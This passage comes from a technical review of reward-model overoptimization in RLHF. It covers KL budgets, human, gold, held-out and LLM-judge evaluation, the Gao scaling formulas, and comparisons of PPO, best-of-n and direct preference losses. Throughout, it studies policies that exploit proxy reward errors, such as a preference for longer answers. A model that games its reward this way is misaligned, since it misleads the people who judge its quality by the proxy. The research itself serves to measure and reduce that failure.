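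The larger problem is that a KL of 0.10 is tiny. Best-of-2, the weakest form of best-of-n, already has a KL of 0.19 when there are no ties. Choi and colleagues calculated the KL for 191 combinations of proxy and target at eleven values of n from 2 to 64, and only 4 of the 2,101 results were inside the window. All four were best-of-2 on texts where 85% to 89% of the items shared the top score, so choosing between two usually changed nothing. The final summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues had KLs 140 to 180 times as large as 0.10. A negative B also means only that the gain is slowing, and does not predict a later fall. PACE can therefore help a developer decide whether a proxy is worth optimizing, but not how large a KL budget to set.

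The researchers also tested the forecast on a real training method, using DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 968 preference pairs. Each pair contained the best and worst of eight answers according to one reward model, and a different reward model stood in for true quality. For each of 200 new prompts, they took 32 existing answers and reweighted them by how much more likely DPO had made each one. At an average KL of 0.04, the gain was 0.021, about half of the 0.042 that ideal reweighting by the proxy score would have given at the same KL.

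DPO training on pairs thus used its small KL budget much less efficiently than the ideal solution. The PACE forecast was about 0.038, close to the ideal gain but nearly double the actual gain. Its average error was 0.017, only slightly below the 0.021 from predicting no gain. No people rated these answers, so the test adds no human evidence on DPO.

### How far people agree with each other

Human ratings are noisy, and they become noisier as policies improve. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often two judges choose the same summary when both summaries come from the same model:

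| Source of the two summaries | Two labelers | Labeler and 6.7B reward model | Labeler and 1.3B reward model | Labeler and the longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 69% | 71% | 66% | 54% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 71% | 70% | 68% | 57% |
| 6.7B model after PPO | 60% | 62% | 57% | 56% |

Random guessing would give 50% agreement. On summaries from the supervised models, the larger reward model agreed with a labeler about as often as another labeler did. On summaries from the PPO policy, agreement with a labeler fell by about 8 to 10 points for both labelers and reward models, although the figure for agreement between labelers has a standard error of 6 points. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their final reward model picked the reply that people preferred in 74% of pairs from their base models, 70% of pairs that included best-of-n samples, and 67% of pairs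 from models trained with reinforcement learning. Better answers are harder to tell apart, so each comparison gives the least information near the peak of the true-quality curve, where a developer has to choose a budget.

Collecting more comparisons reduces the noise but costs more. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to have people judge one model on 805 instructions, which gave win rates with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. At that precision, two checkpoints must differ by roughly 5 percentage points before the difference is clearly more than chance. A curve with ten checkpoints would cost about $2,400, and halving the standard error would cost four times as much. Having several people judge the same pair also helps. In the summarization project, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time.

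Collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that the raters share. The crowdworkers in Dubois and colleagues' experiments preferred longer answers, and optimizing with best-of-16 raised the average length from 278 characters to 570. In the summarization experiments, length accounted for about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and the supervised model of the same size. The researchers estimated this with a logistic regression that predicts the labeler's choice from the identity of the two policies and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the lengths equal in the fitted model gives a length-controlled win rate. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, this was about 65% against the human-written summaries, roughly 5 points lower than the raw win rate.

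Correcting for length can remove real gains in quality, because some of the added text may be useful. But without the correction, human ratings can keep rising partly because the answers are getting longer.

### Gold reward models

In a controlled experiment, researchers can replace the human judge with a large reward model. This gold reward model labels the proxy's training data and later scores the optimized policies. Once the gold model is built, each further judgment takes only computing time, which let Gao and colleagues follow best-of-n as far as n = 60,000. The gold score is also exactly what the proxy is meant to imitate, so any gap between the two scores is the proxy's error, not rater noise.

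However, the experiment cannot detect errors in the gold model itself. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy learns to do the same from its labels, the policy writes longer answers, and the gold score rises. People might already dislike answers that both models still score highly, in which case human ratings would start to fall before the gold score does.

Reward models do have a length bias. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries, then checked whether the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher. It did for 89% of the edits that made a summary longer but only 66% of those that made it shorter. Other people preferred the edited version 89% of the time when the edit made it longer and 76% when the edit made it shorter. The agreement rates in the table above show that a reward model of this size is about as good as one labeler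 on ordinary summaries but worse on the output of an optimized policy. This is a further reason for caution, because a gold model has to score that kind of output. These figures come from reward models trained for summarization, and a larger gold model may do better.

A gold model may also be too consistent. People often contradict each other and themselves, which makes a proxy trained on their labels less accurate. A gold model that always picks the same winner for a given pair produces less noisy labels, so a proxy trained on them may tolerate more optimization than one trained on the same number of human labels. The KL at which a gold curve peaks therefore doesn't reliably predict where quality will peak in a project with human labels. Comparisons between methods are less affected by this problem when all the methods use the same proxy and gold model.

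### Held-out reward models

A cheaper check is to train two reward models on separate halves of the human comparisons, optimize against one and evaluate with the other. When Bai and colleagues did this with their chat data, the two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The gap grew as scores rose, and larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

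This check needs no new labels, but each model trains on only half the data. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and Nakano and colleagues found about 1.8. Splitting the comparisons in two should therefore lower accuracy by one or two percentage points.

Its main weakness is that the two models can make the same mistakes, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Both learn from the same raters' judgments of answers from the same sources, and they often start from the same language model. Suppose true quality has variance 4 across answers, an error common to both models has variance 1, and each model also has its own error with variance 1, all independent and normally distributed. Optimizing against the first model until its score rises by 6 points then raises the second model's score by 5 and true quality by 4. Judging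 by the gap between the models, the proxy overstates the gain by 1 point, but it really overstates it by 2. If the whole error were common to both models, there would be no gap. A preference for length is likely to be such an error, since the raters' choices reflect it in both halves of the data.

A held-out reward model is good at detecting errors peculiar to one proxy. When its score starts to diverge from the proxy's, that is a warning that optimization has gone too far, but agreement between the two scores is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. The optimization method also matters. Nakano and colleagues found that a held-out reward model predicted human preferences well for best-of-n, but they limited this finding to policies that had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

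### LLM judges

The most common substitute for human raters in recent work is a strong language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues measured how well such judges match people, using OpenAI models. Their pool of 13 combinations of model and prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for a fourth crowdworker. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. A thousand model judgments cost $12, compared with $300 for human ones. Newer judges are much more capable, but disagreement among the crowdworkers limits how high any judge could score on this test.

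The pool ranked the tested systems well, with a rank correlation of 0.98 against the order from human feedback and human evaluation. It was less accurate about the size of the differences. GPT-4's answers beat Davinci003's 79% of the time according to the pool and 70% according to people. The pool and the crowdworkers also disagreed about which of two supervised models was better when the models were only a few points apart. Neighboring checkpoints near the peak of a curve can easily be that close, so an LLM judge may put the peak in the wrong place even if it ranks very different systems correctly. The simulated judges shared the crowdworkers' preference for longer answers, so using them instead of crowdworkers does not address padding.

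The most serious problem appeared when the same judge labeled the training data and evaluated the result. Dubois and colleagues repeated their overoptimization experiment with two kinds of simulated labels. In the first version, the 13 judges labeled the data and the team flipped 25% of the labels at random. The win rate rose and then fell, as it had with people. In the second version, a single GPT-4 prompt did all the labeling and judging, and the win rate did not fall. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO, which it did not with human labels and human judges.

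Crowdworkers did both the labeling and the judging in the human experiment, and the decline still appeared, so having the same labeler and judge does not by itself explain the difference between the two versions. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels partly explain the decline. A single crowdworker's choice differed from the majority of other choices 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. Noisy labels make a worse reward model, which the policy can exploit sooner. Consistent with this, flipping labels at random seemed to be enough to bring the decline back.

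Crowdworkers evaluated only one of the policies that GPT-4 kept rating highly, a PPO checkpoint from fairly early in training. It won 50% of comparisons with Davinci003, compared with 44% for the supervised starting model, 55% for the best policy trained on human labels, and 43% for a PPO policy trained on the noisier simulated labels. Training on GPT-4's consistent labels had therefore produced a real improvement by that point. It is unknown whether people would have kept preferring the later checkpoints, and GPT-4's own win rate cannot settle this because the policies were trained on its labels.

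## Drawing the curve and telling a new curve from a new position on it

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model and OpenAI's GPT-3 models to draw the first detailed curves of true quality against distance. Those models are now very old, but researchers still used the same design in 2026. Later papers often revisit two of the findings: a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, and PPO used far more KL than best-of-n.

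### The 2022 experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. A policy fine-tuned on human-written answers produced pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one was always labeled as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which the researchers set aside 10% for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and had the gold model score the resulting answers.

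All but one set of the PPO experiments ran without a KL penalty. The best-of-n experiments used a single pool of N answers to calculate the expected true quality for every n up to N. When the pool is sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the answer at position i is the best of n random draws with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The expected true quality is the average of the gold scores weighted by these probabilities.

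The team shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A true quality of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. True quality varies erratically on single prompts, and the curves become smooth only after averaging over many of them. The gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, so it is an imperfect measure of quality.

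### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula with two constants fits the gold scores of each method, where d is the square root of the KL:

Best-of-n: true quality = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: true quality = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The researchers attribute b mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

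The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/2b. Putting this into the formula gives a height of a²/2b − a²/4b = a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). At that point a − b·log d equals b, so the height is b·d.

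Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.54 and b = 0.18 for PPO. These numbers are invented, but they give curves roughly like those in the paper.

| KL (nats) | d | n needed | True quality, best-of-n | True quality, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 150 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 6.25 | 2.50 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 0.94 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
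| 54.6 | 7.39 | – | – | 1.33 (peak) |
| 100 | 10.0 | – | – | 1.26 |
| 403 | 20.1 | – | – | 0.00 |

Best-of-n quality would fall back to its starting level at twice the peak distance, or a KL of 25 nats. Reaching that KL would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so best-of-n can hardly lose that much quality in practice. PPO can lose that much because it only needs more training steps to get there.

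The PPO peak is hard to locate because its position depends exponentially on a/b. In this example, overestimating a/b by 10% moves the predicted peak from 55 nats to almost 100. This error has little effect on quality, which is still 94% of the maximum at 100 nats because the curve is flat near the top. For best-of-n, the same error would raise the KL of the predicted peak by 21%.

### What the formulas leave open

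"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found both formulas by trial and error. The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it fitted data collected after it was chosen. The paper settled on it with data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning passed a weaker check, in which the paper fitted the constants at low KL and compared the extrapolation with existing runs.

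The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting point, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed the slope but made the extrapolations substantially worse. Replacing it with a power of d also keeps the slope finite, but this adds a third constant, and the best fits used powers so small that the curve was almost the same as the original. The flaw hardly affects the peak, since the formula in the example gives a quality of only 0.014 at d = 0.01, but it makes the formula unreliable for very small KL budgets.

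Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores badly, and their fits underestimated the proxy score at higher KL. The two formulas therefore predict true quality from KL, not from an observed proxy score.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true quality has at most one turning point as best-of-n selection becomes stronger, whether the curve is plotted against n or KL. The turning point can be a peak or a trough, where quality falls first and then rises. The result covers best-of-n and similar sampling methods, but not PPO.

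The basic pattern also appears in models other than OpenAI's. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced it for best-of-n and PPO with the open Pythia models and a gold reward model from the AlpacaFarm project. With best-of-n, the decline was hard to see at the values of n the team could run, so they made 25% of the labels wrong to make it visible.

### Three possible outcomes

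A new training method can produce a better policy than the old one in three ways, and plotting true quality against KL can distinguish them.

| Outcome | Quality at equal KL | Height of the peak | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| New position | The same | The same | Nothing that a different β or an earlier stop would not give |
| Stretched axis | Different, until one factor rescales d for the whole curve | The same, at a different KL | The same quality for less KL, or for more |
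| New curve | Different, and no single factor aligns the curves | Usually different | Better answers than the old method can reach, if the new curve is higher |

In the length example from the first section, the KL penalty gave a true quality of 0.69 at 2.8 nats, and a hypothetical new penalty gave 1.5. If the new policy's KL is about 1.3 nats, it is on the old curve, because the original penalty also gives 1.5 at that distance. If its KL is still 2.8 nats, it is above the old curve.

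If a new method stretches the distance axis, its quality at distance d equals the old method's quality at d/c, for some fixed number c. In the best-of-n formula, this divides a by c and b by c², which leaves the peak height a²/4b unchanged. A method with c below 1 has higher quality at every KL before its own peak, so an advantage at equal KL does not by itself prove that a method can reach better answers. Comparing the peak heights requires running both methods past their peaks. A stretch still matters to a developer who wants low KL for its own sake, for example to preserve variety.

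### Running the comparison

Each method needs runs at several values of β, with checkpoints saved throughout training. The developer measures KL and true quality at every checkpoint, using the same prompts, KL estimator and original reference for all methods. The developer also uses measured KL to plot a policy trained with another divergence, such as a chi-squared penalty, because plotting each method against its own penalty would put the methods on different axes.

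The highest quality at each KL, over all runs and checkpoints, forms the upper envelope, or quality–KL frontier. The old method needs as thorough a sweep as the new one; otherwise the comparison favors whichever method had more attempts. Picking the best of many noisy measurements also exaggerates quality. With ten equally good checkpoints and a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, the highest measured win rate is on average about 2.8 points too high. Choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and rescoring them on another removes this bias.

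Differences between random seeds can be as large as differences between methods, so every setting needs runs from several seeds. The methods' KL ranges also have to overlap. If one method covers 1 to 5 nats and another covers 20 to 50, nobody can tell whether they lie on one curve or two.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how a β sweep can fail to establish the curve's shape. The researchers trained models to write stories with online DPO, which keeps sampling new pairs from the current policy and has a judge label them. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points and the recorded KL at those points from 0.06 to 0.89. But the analysis software had smoothed the KL values before saving them, and some came out negative, so the researchers decline to infer a precise frontier from the chart. The sweep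 also doesn't show where quality would peak, because the smallest β did best.

KL values are hard to compare across models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a training objective without a reference policy and found that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was severely overoptimized at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models. Gao and colleagues had found more consistent results using PPO and ordinary proxies, with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL. A comparison of methods should therefore use the same model throughout.

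A second chart leaves out KL and plots true quality against the proxy score. It shows how much true quality each method gains for a given rise in the proxy score. If two methods look different against KL but alike on this chart, they probably exploit the proxy similarly and differ mainly in how much KL they use.

### PPO against best-of-n

The two methods in the 2022 experiment, PPO and best-of-n, differed in this way. As KL increased, PPO improved and then degraded true quality much more slowly than best-of-n did. The two curves looked far more alike when proxy score was plotted against true quality. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same true quality as best-of-n, but it peaked at a higher true quality.

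PPO's extra KL comes from changes unrelated to the proxy score. The KL between a policy and its reference is exactly the sum of two parts, the KL between their distributions of proxy scores and the average KL between their choices among answers with the same score. The second part is zero for best-of-n, which selects only by score and so never changes the mix of equally scored answers. It is also zero for the ideal solution to the RLHF objective. PPO changes the model's weights, which also affects features unrelated to the score. If training teaches the policy to open every answer with a greeting that the reference used 1% of the time, that alone adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is as much KL as best-of-270 uses, even if the greeting changes neither the proxy score nor the true score.

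Gao and colleagues similarly conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much optimization different methods have done, because some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting any reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially. Within one method, KL remained useful and gave clean trends. It grows roughly with log n for best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of training steps for PPO without a penalty.

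Stretching the axis explains most of the difference between the two methods. It does not explain PPO's higher peak, because stretching leaves the height unchanged. The fitted formulas also have different shapes, so no single stretch factor can align them. At twice the distance where each method peaks, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while PPO has kept 61% of its peak gain.

Stiennon and colleagues reported similar human ratings for PPO and best-of-n at equal proxy scores, as we would expect if the axis were stretched. Human ratings give less support to the higher PPO peak, since people preferred best-of-64 to PPO in the WebGPT experiments, though that gap may have had other causes.

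If wasted KL is the cause, the ideal RLHF solution should behave more like best-of-n than PPO does. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) applied the ideal solution and best-of-n to the same pools of answers and found that peak quality grew with the amount of preference data in the same way for both.

### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty in only one set of PPO runs, where they varied its strength and kept the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. True quality depended only on the KL that a run had reached, regardless of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the KL level off sooner, and quality leveled off with it. Stopping an unpenalized run at the same KL would have given the same quality, so the penalty only moved the policy to a new position along the same curve.

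The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL. This makes sense, because a penalty discourages changes that use KL without raising the score, which brings PPO closer to the ideal solution. But true quality did not measurably improve. The gap between proxy score and true quality was therefore larger in the penalized runs, and they would have misled a developer watching only the proxy more than the unpenalized runs.

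Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, although training may need more steps to reach that KL. If so, penalized runs should have higher true quality than unpenalized runs at the same KL, and would therefore lie on a new curve. The 2022 results contradict this for the setup they cover, but Gao and colleagues saw signs that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size.

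Later experiments with several penalty strengths do not settle the disagreement, mostly because they do not compare true quality at equal KL:

- In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO lowered the proxy score and raised the win rate. A policy that had gone past its peak would improve in this way if the penalty only held it back, but it would also improve if the penalty created a better curve. Capping the reward had a similar effect.
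- Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar overoptimization in every case, which the researchers call consistent with the 2022 finding. But a penalty that works like early stopping should prevent the decline once it is strong enough. None of these did, and without KL values it is unclear whether they were simply too weak.
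- *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty strength for PPO and for a new algorithm, KLQ, which learns a value for each possible next token. The two had very similar curves of reward model score against KL, on summarization and on dialogue. This is what one shared curve would look like, but the vertical axis shows only a reward model's score.

A higher curve of proxy score against KL is also weak evidence of better true quality. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) added a second KL penalty to PPO, which measures distance from the current policy. Their method earned more reward than standard PPO at equal KL, and the gap grew as KL increased. But standard PPO falls short of the ideal solution, so a better optimizer can raise this curve without improving true quality, as the KL penalty did in 2022.

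Some evidence suggests that quality improved too. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, the modified PPO beat the starting model in 88% of comparisons, compared with 81% for standard PPO, and it beat standard PPO in 59% of direct comparisons. These win rates were not measured at equal KL, so the difference could reflect a new position on the same curve rather than a new curve.

Adding the second penalty appears to give training the same ideal endpoint as using a smaller β. The two penalties together act like a single KL penalty toward a blend of the original reference and the current policy, in which the original has weight α. If training converges, the current policy and the solution are the same, and the formula reduces to the usual RLHF solution with penalty strength αβ. Any new curve therefore has to come from the path that training takes.

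### Two candidates for a new curve

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, reports a difference that also seems to come from the training path. The researchers periodically reset the reference to the current policy. After one round, the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the next round gives π_ref × exp(2r/β). After i rounds, the result is the same as training once with penalty strength β/i, so in theory resets only move the policy along the curve.

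Researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. When they plotted the gold score against KL from the initial model, no fixed penalty strength matched the runs with resets. By this comparison, the resets produced a higher curve, not just a new position on the old one. The win rate against the reference summaries rose from 62% to 78%.

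The researchers attribute the gain to flatter solutions, meaning policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly. Late in each round, the gradient shrank and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own answers. In 2022, Gao and colleagues made a possibly related observation that they could not explain. PPO's clip, which restrains the policy relative to a recent copy of itself, appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

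Resets do not always help. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 82.0% with them and 82.5% without. On general instructions, with early stopping and GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, resets scored within a point of an ordinary KL penalty for two model sizes and nearly four points below it for the third.

The other candidate, from Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changes how much training relies on each answer. Their base method, a variant of GRPO called Dr.GRPO, reinforces an answer if it scores above the average for its prompt and suppresses it if it scores below. An error in the reward model does the most harm when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average. For each answer, the new method, SignCert-PO, computes the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move it to the other side:

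Δ = |score − group average| / distance of the answer's features from the group's average features

It then multiplies the answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold set from each batch. Answers with Δ far above ε keep almost their full effect, those with Δ close to ε have little, and those with Δ below ε push training in the opposite direction.

With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and β = 0.01, the gold score under plain Dr.GRPO peaked at a KL of about 100 nats and then collapsed. SignCert-PO ended training with a gold score above that peak, at a much lower KL. This indicates a new curve rather than a new position on the old one, because even stopping Dr.GRPO at its peak would not have matched SignCert-PO. The new curve is also more than the old one stretched along the KL axis, since stretching would not raise the peak. Final win rates over three seeds were 60% for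 SignCert-PO and 21% for Dr.GRPO. At β = 0.001 both methods collapsed, so SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty.

The comparison is incomplete because the chart against KL shows plain Dr.GRPO at one penalty strength instead of the upper envelope over several. The researchers also chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, so the judge was not completely separate from training. The two candidates are not fully independent evidence, since the papers share three authors and their clearest results come from the same base model and summarization task.

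Some methods can plausibly improve on a KL penalty, because KL takes no account of where the reward model is reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted a policy's answers by whether every token was supported, meaning that the reward model's training data made it possible in that position. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when all tokens were supported and 58% when some were not. A KL penalty discourages movement away from the reference in both cases, whereas their method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the rest unchanged.

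Ono and colleagues tested this method on summarization. Compared with plain Dr.GRPO, it raised the final win rate for the two smaller models, from 21% to 40% and from 67% to 78%. It lowered the win rate for the two larger ones, from 64% to 50% and from 90% to 63%, though with a single seed for each.

Collecting new labels should change the curve more reliably, at least according to the 2022 formula. Suppose a developer splits the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, true quality becomes

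d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The extra term, b·d·log k, raises the curve at every distance. It multiplies both the position and height of the peak by k, so two rounds would double PPO's best quality in the earlier example from 1.33 to 2.66. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds are too short.

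## Comparing direct preference losses and sources of training samples

A developer who trains directly on preference pairs, instead of using PPO or best-of-n, must choose a loss and a source for the answers in the pairs. In experiments from 2024, changing the loss mostly moved the policy along the same curve of quality against KL. Training on answers from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset gave higher quality at the same KL. Later methods were designed to achieve this improvement without new samples, but their results are less conclusive.

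### Different losses, same divergence

DPO, IPO and SLiC differ only in the loss they apply to the margin m. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang and colleagues point out that all three losses (logistic, squared and hinge) are standard for training a classifier, which in this case predicts which of two answers is preferred. Other classification losses also give new alignment methods, and the researchers tried the exponential loss, the Savage loss and a truncated squared loss that stays at zero once the margin passes its target.

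All three methods aim for an optimum regularized by the same KL divergence, but each loss fits the reward differently. Suppose a developer trains a reward model by applying one of these losses to the difference between two scores, then solves the KL-penalized objective. As in the derivation of DPO, the score difference for any pair equals m, so fitting the reward and fitting the policy are the same problem, and the paper proves that they have the same solution.

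If a prompt has two answers, A and B, with many preference labels, and a share p of raters prefers A, the best-fitting score gap between A and B is log(p/(1 − p)) for DPO and 2p − 1 for IPO. For SLiC, the gap is 1 if any majority prefers A.

| Raters who prefer A | Gap under DPO | Gap under IPO | Gap under SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
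| 100% | Infinite | 1 | 1 or more |

IPO's gap never exceeds 1, and SLiC's gap depends mostly on which answer the majority prefers. With more than two answers, IPO's reward measures how likely raters are to prefer an answer over a random one from the dataset.

If the reference policy gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each, and 80% of raters prefer A, the solutions at β = 1 have KLs of 0.19 nats for DPO, 0.11 for SLiC and 0.04 for IPO. Lowering IPO's β to 0.43 gives the same policy as DPO. With two answers, the losses therefore produce different points on the same curve. With three or more, they space the scores differently, so adjusting β may not make two losses give the same policy, and their curves could differ. The proof also assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the data cover every possible answer, which no real dataset does. Only experiments can show whether the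 curves differ in practice.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using one pass through 92,000 preference pairs. They trained each model size with each of three losses at seven values of β, for 63 runs in all. A GPT-4 model compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single point.

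Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased under all three losses. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a small β did best within the first quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. The policies had not seen any pair twice, so repeated examples cannot explain the decline. Each run had only a few checkpoints, so the exact peak is uncertain. Still, a developer who trains for a full epoch (one pass through the data) and keeps only the final policy may miss a much better earlier one.

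The smallest model moved farthest from its reference, had low win rates, and began to decline almost immediately. The largest declined less. Gemma-2-2B also showed overoptimization when trained on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO and SLiC.

The team then fitted the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning to the results, using win rates in place of gold scores. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the form of the 2022 formula for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data therefore support plotting quality against d but do not show which formula applies. The two formulas predict very different losses of quality far beyond the peak, so neither is reliable outside the measured range.

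The usual training statistics did not identify the best policy. For DPO and SLiC, the share of preference pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no more useful. A developer therefore has to sample answers and judge them to find the best policy.

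Adding a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not prevent the decline either. The correction changed the quality–KL frontier, and the corrected policies had higher win rates after adjustment for length. But they did worse than the standard policies at low KL, and their quality still fell at high KL, possibly more sharply. These methods therefore exploit other features besides length.

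In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar early peak in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, which they trained on summaries labeled by a gold reward model. At β = 0.01, DPO and several variants performed best after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined.

### Why IPO looked safer

IPO did best in the 2024 Pythia experiments. It had lower KL at the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline in quality. IPO may have a better curve of quality against KL, or its runs may have followed the same curve as the other losses and stopped before the decline began.

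The experiments in *Generalized Preference Optimization* favor the second explanation. Tang and colleagues compared six losses on the same summarization task, with an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model as the judge. They varied β from 0.01 to 100 and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000. The six curves of win rate against KL looked similar and peaked at about the same point. For each β, they also recorded the 90th percentile of the win rates, which is less sensitive to a single lucky checkpoint than the maximum is. By this measure, the squared and truncated squared losses did best at a β of about 1, and most of the others did best at about 10.

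The team also had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge 2,000 summaries per policy. The losses again reached similar peaks, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. IPO therefore seems to have been at a different point on the same curve. Small differences remain possible, because the researchers compared the curves mostly by eye. The exponential loss seemed slightly better than the rest, though they caution that the difference may not be statistically significant.

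Model quality also declines under IPO when training goes far enough. Gorbatovski and colleagues saw this at high KL with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and used a reward model to estimate their win rates against other chatbots. In the 7-billion-parameter runs with the largest likelihood gaps between chosen and rejected answers, the estimated win rate fell after about 1,000 steps, especially for DPO and IPO. Their charts confirm the decline but do not show the KL at which it begins, because they do not plot KL.

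Chat benchmarks do not show a consistent advantage for IPO either. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a strong baseline, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for answer length. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured 36.1% for IPO and 33.9% for DPO. But *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites results from an earlier paper in which DPO led by 40.3% to 35.6%.

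### Fresh samples against a fixed dataset

Direct losses can also be applied online, to new pairs of answers that the current policy writes and a judge labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared this with offline training, using the IPO loss for both so that only the source of the answers differed.

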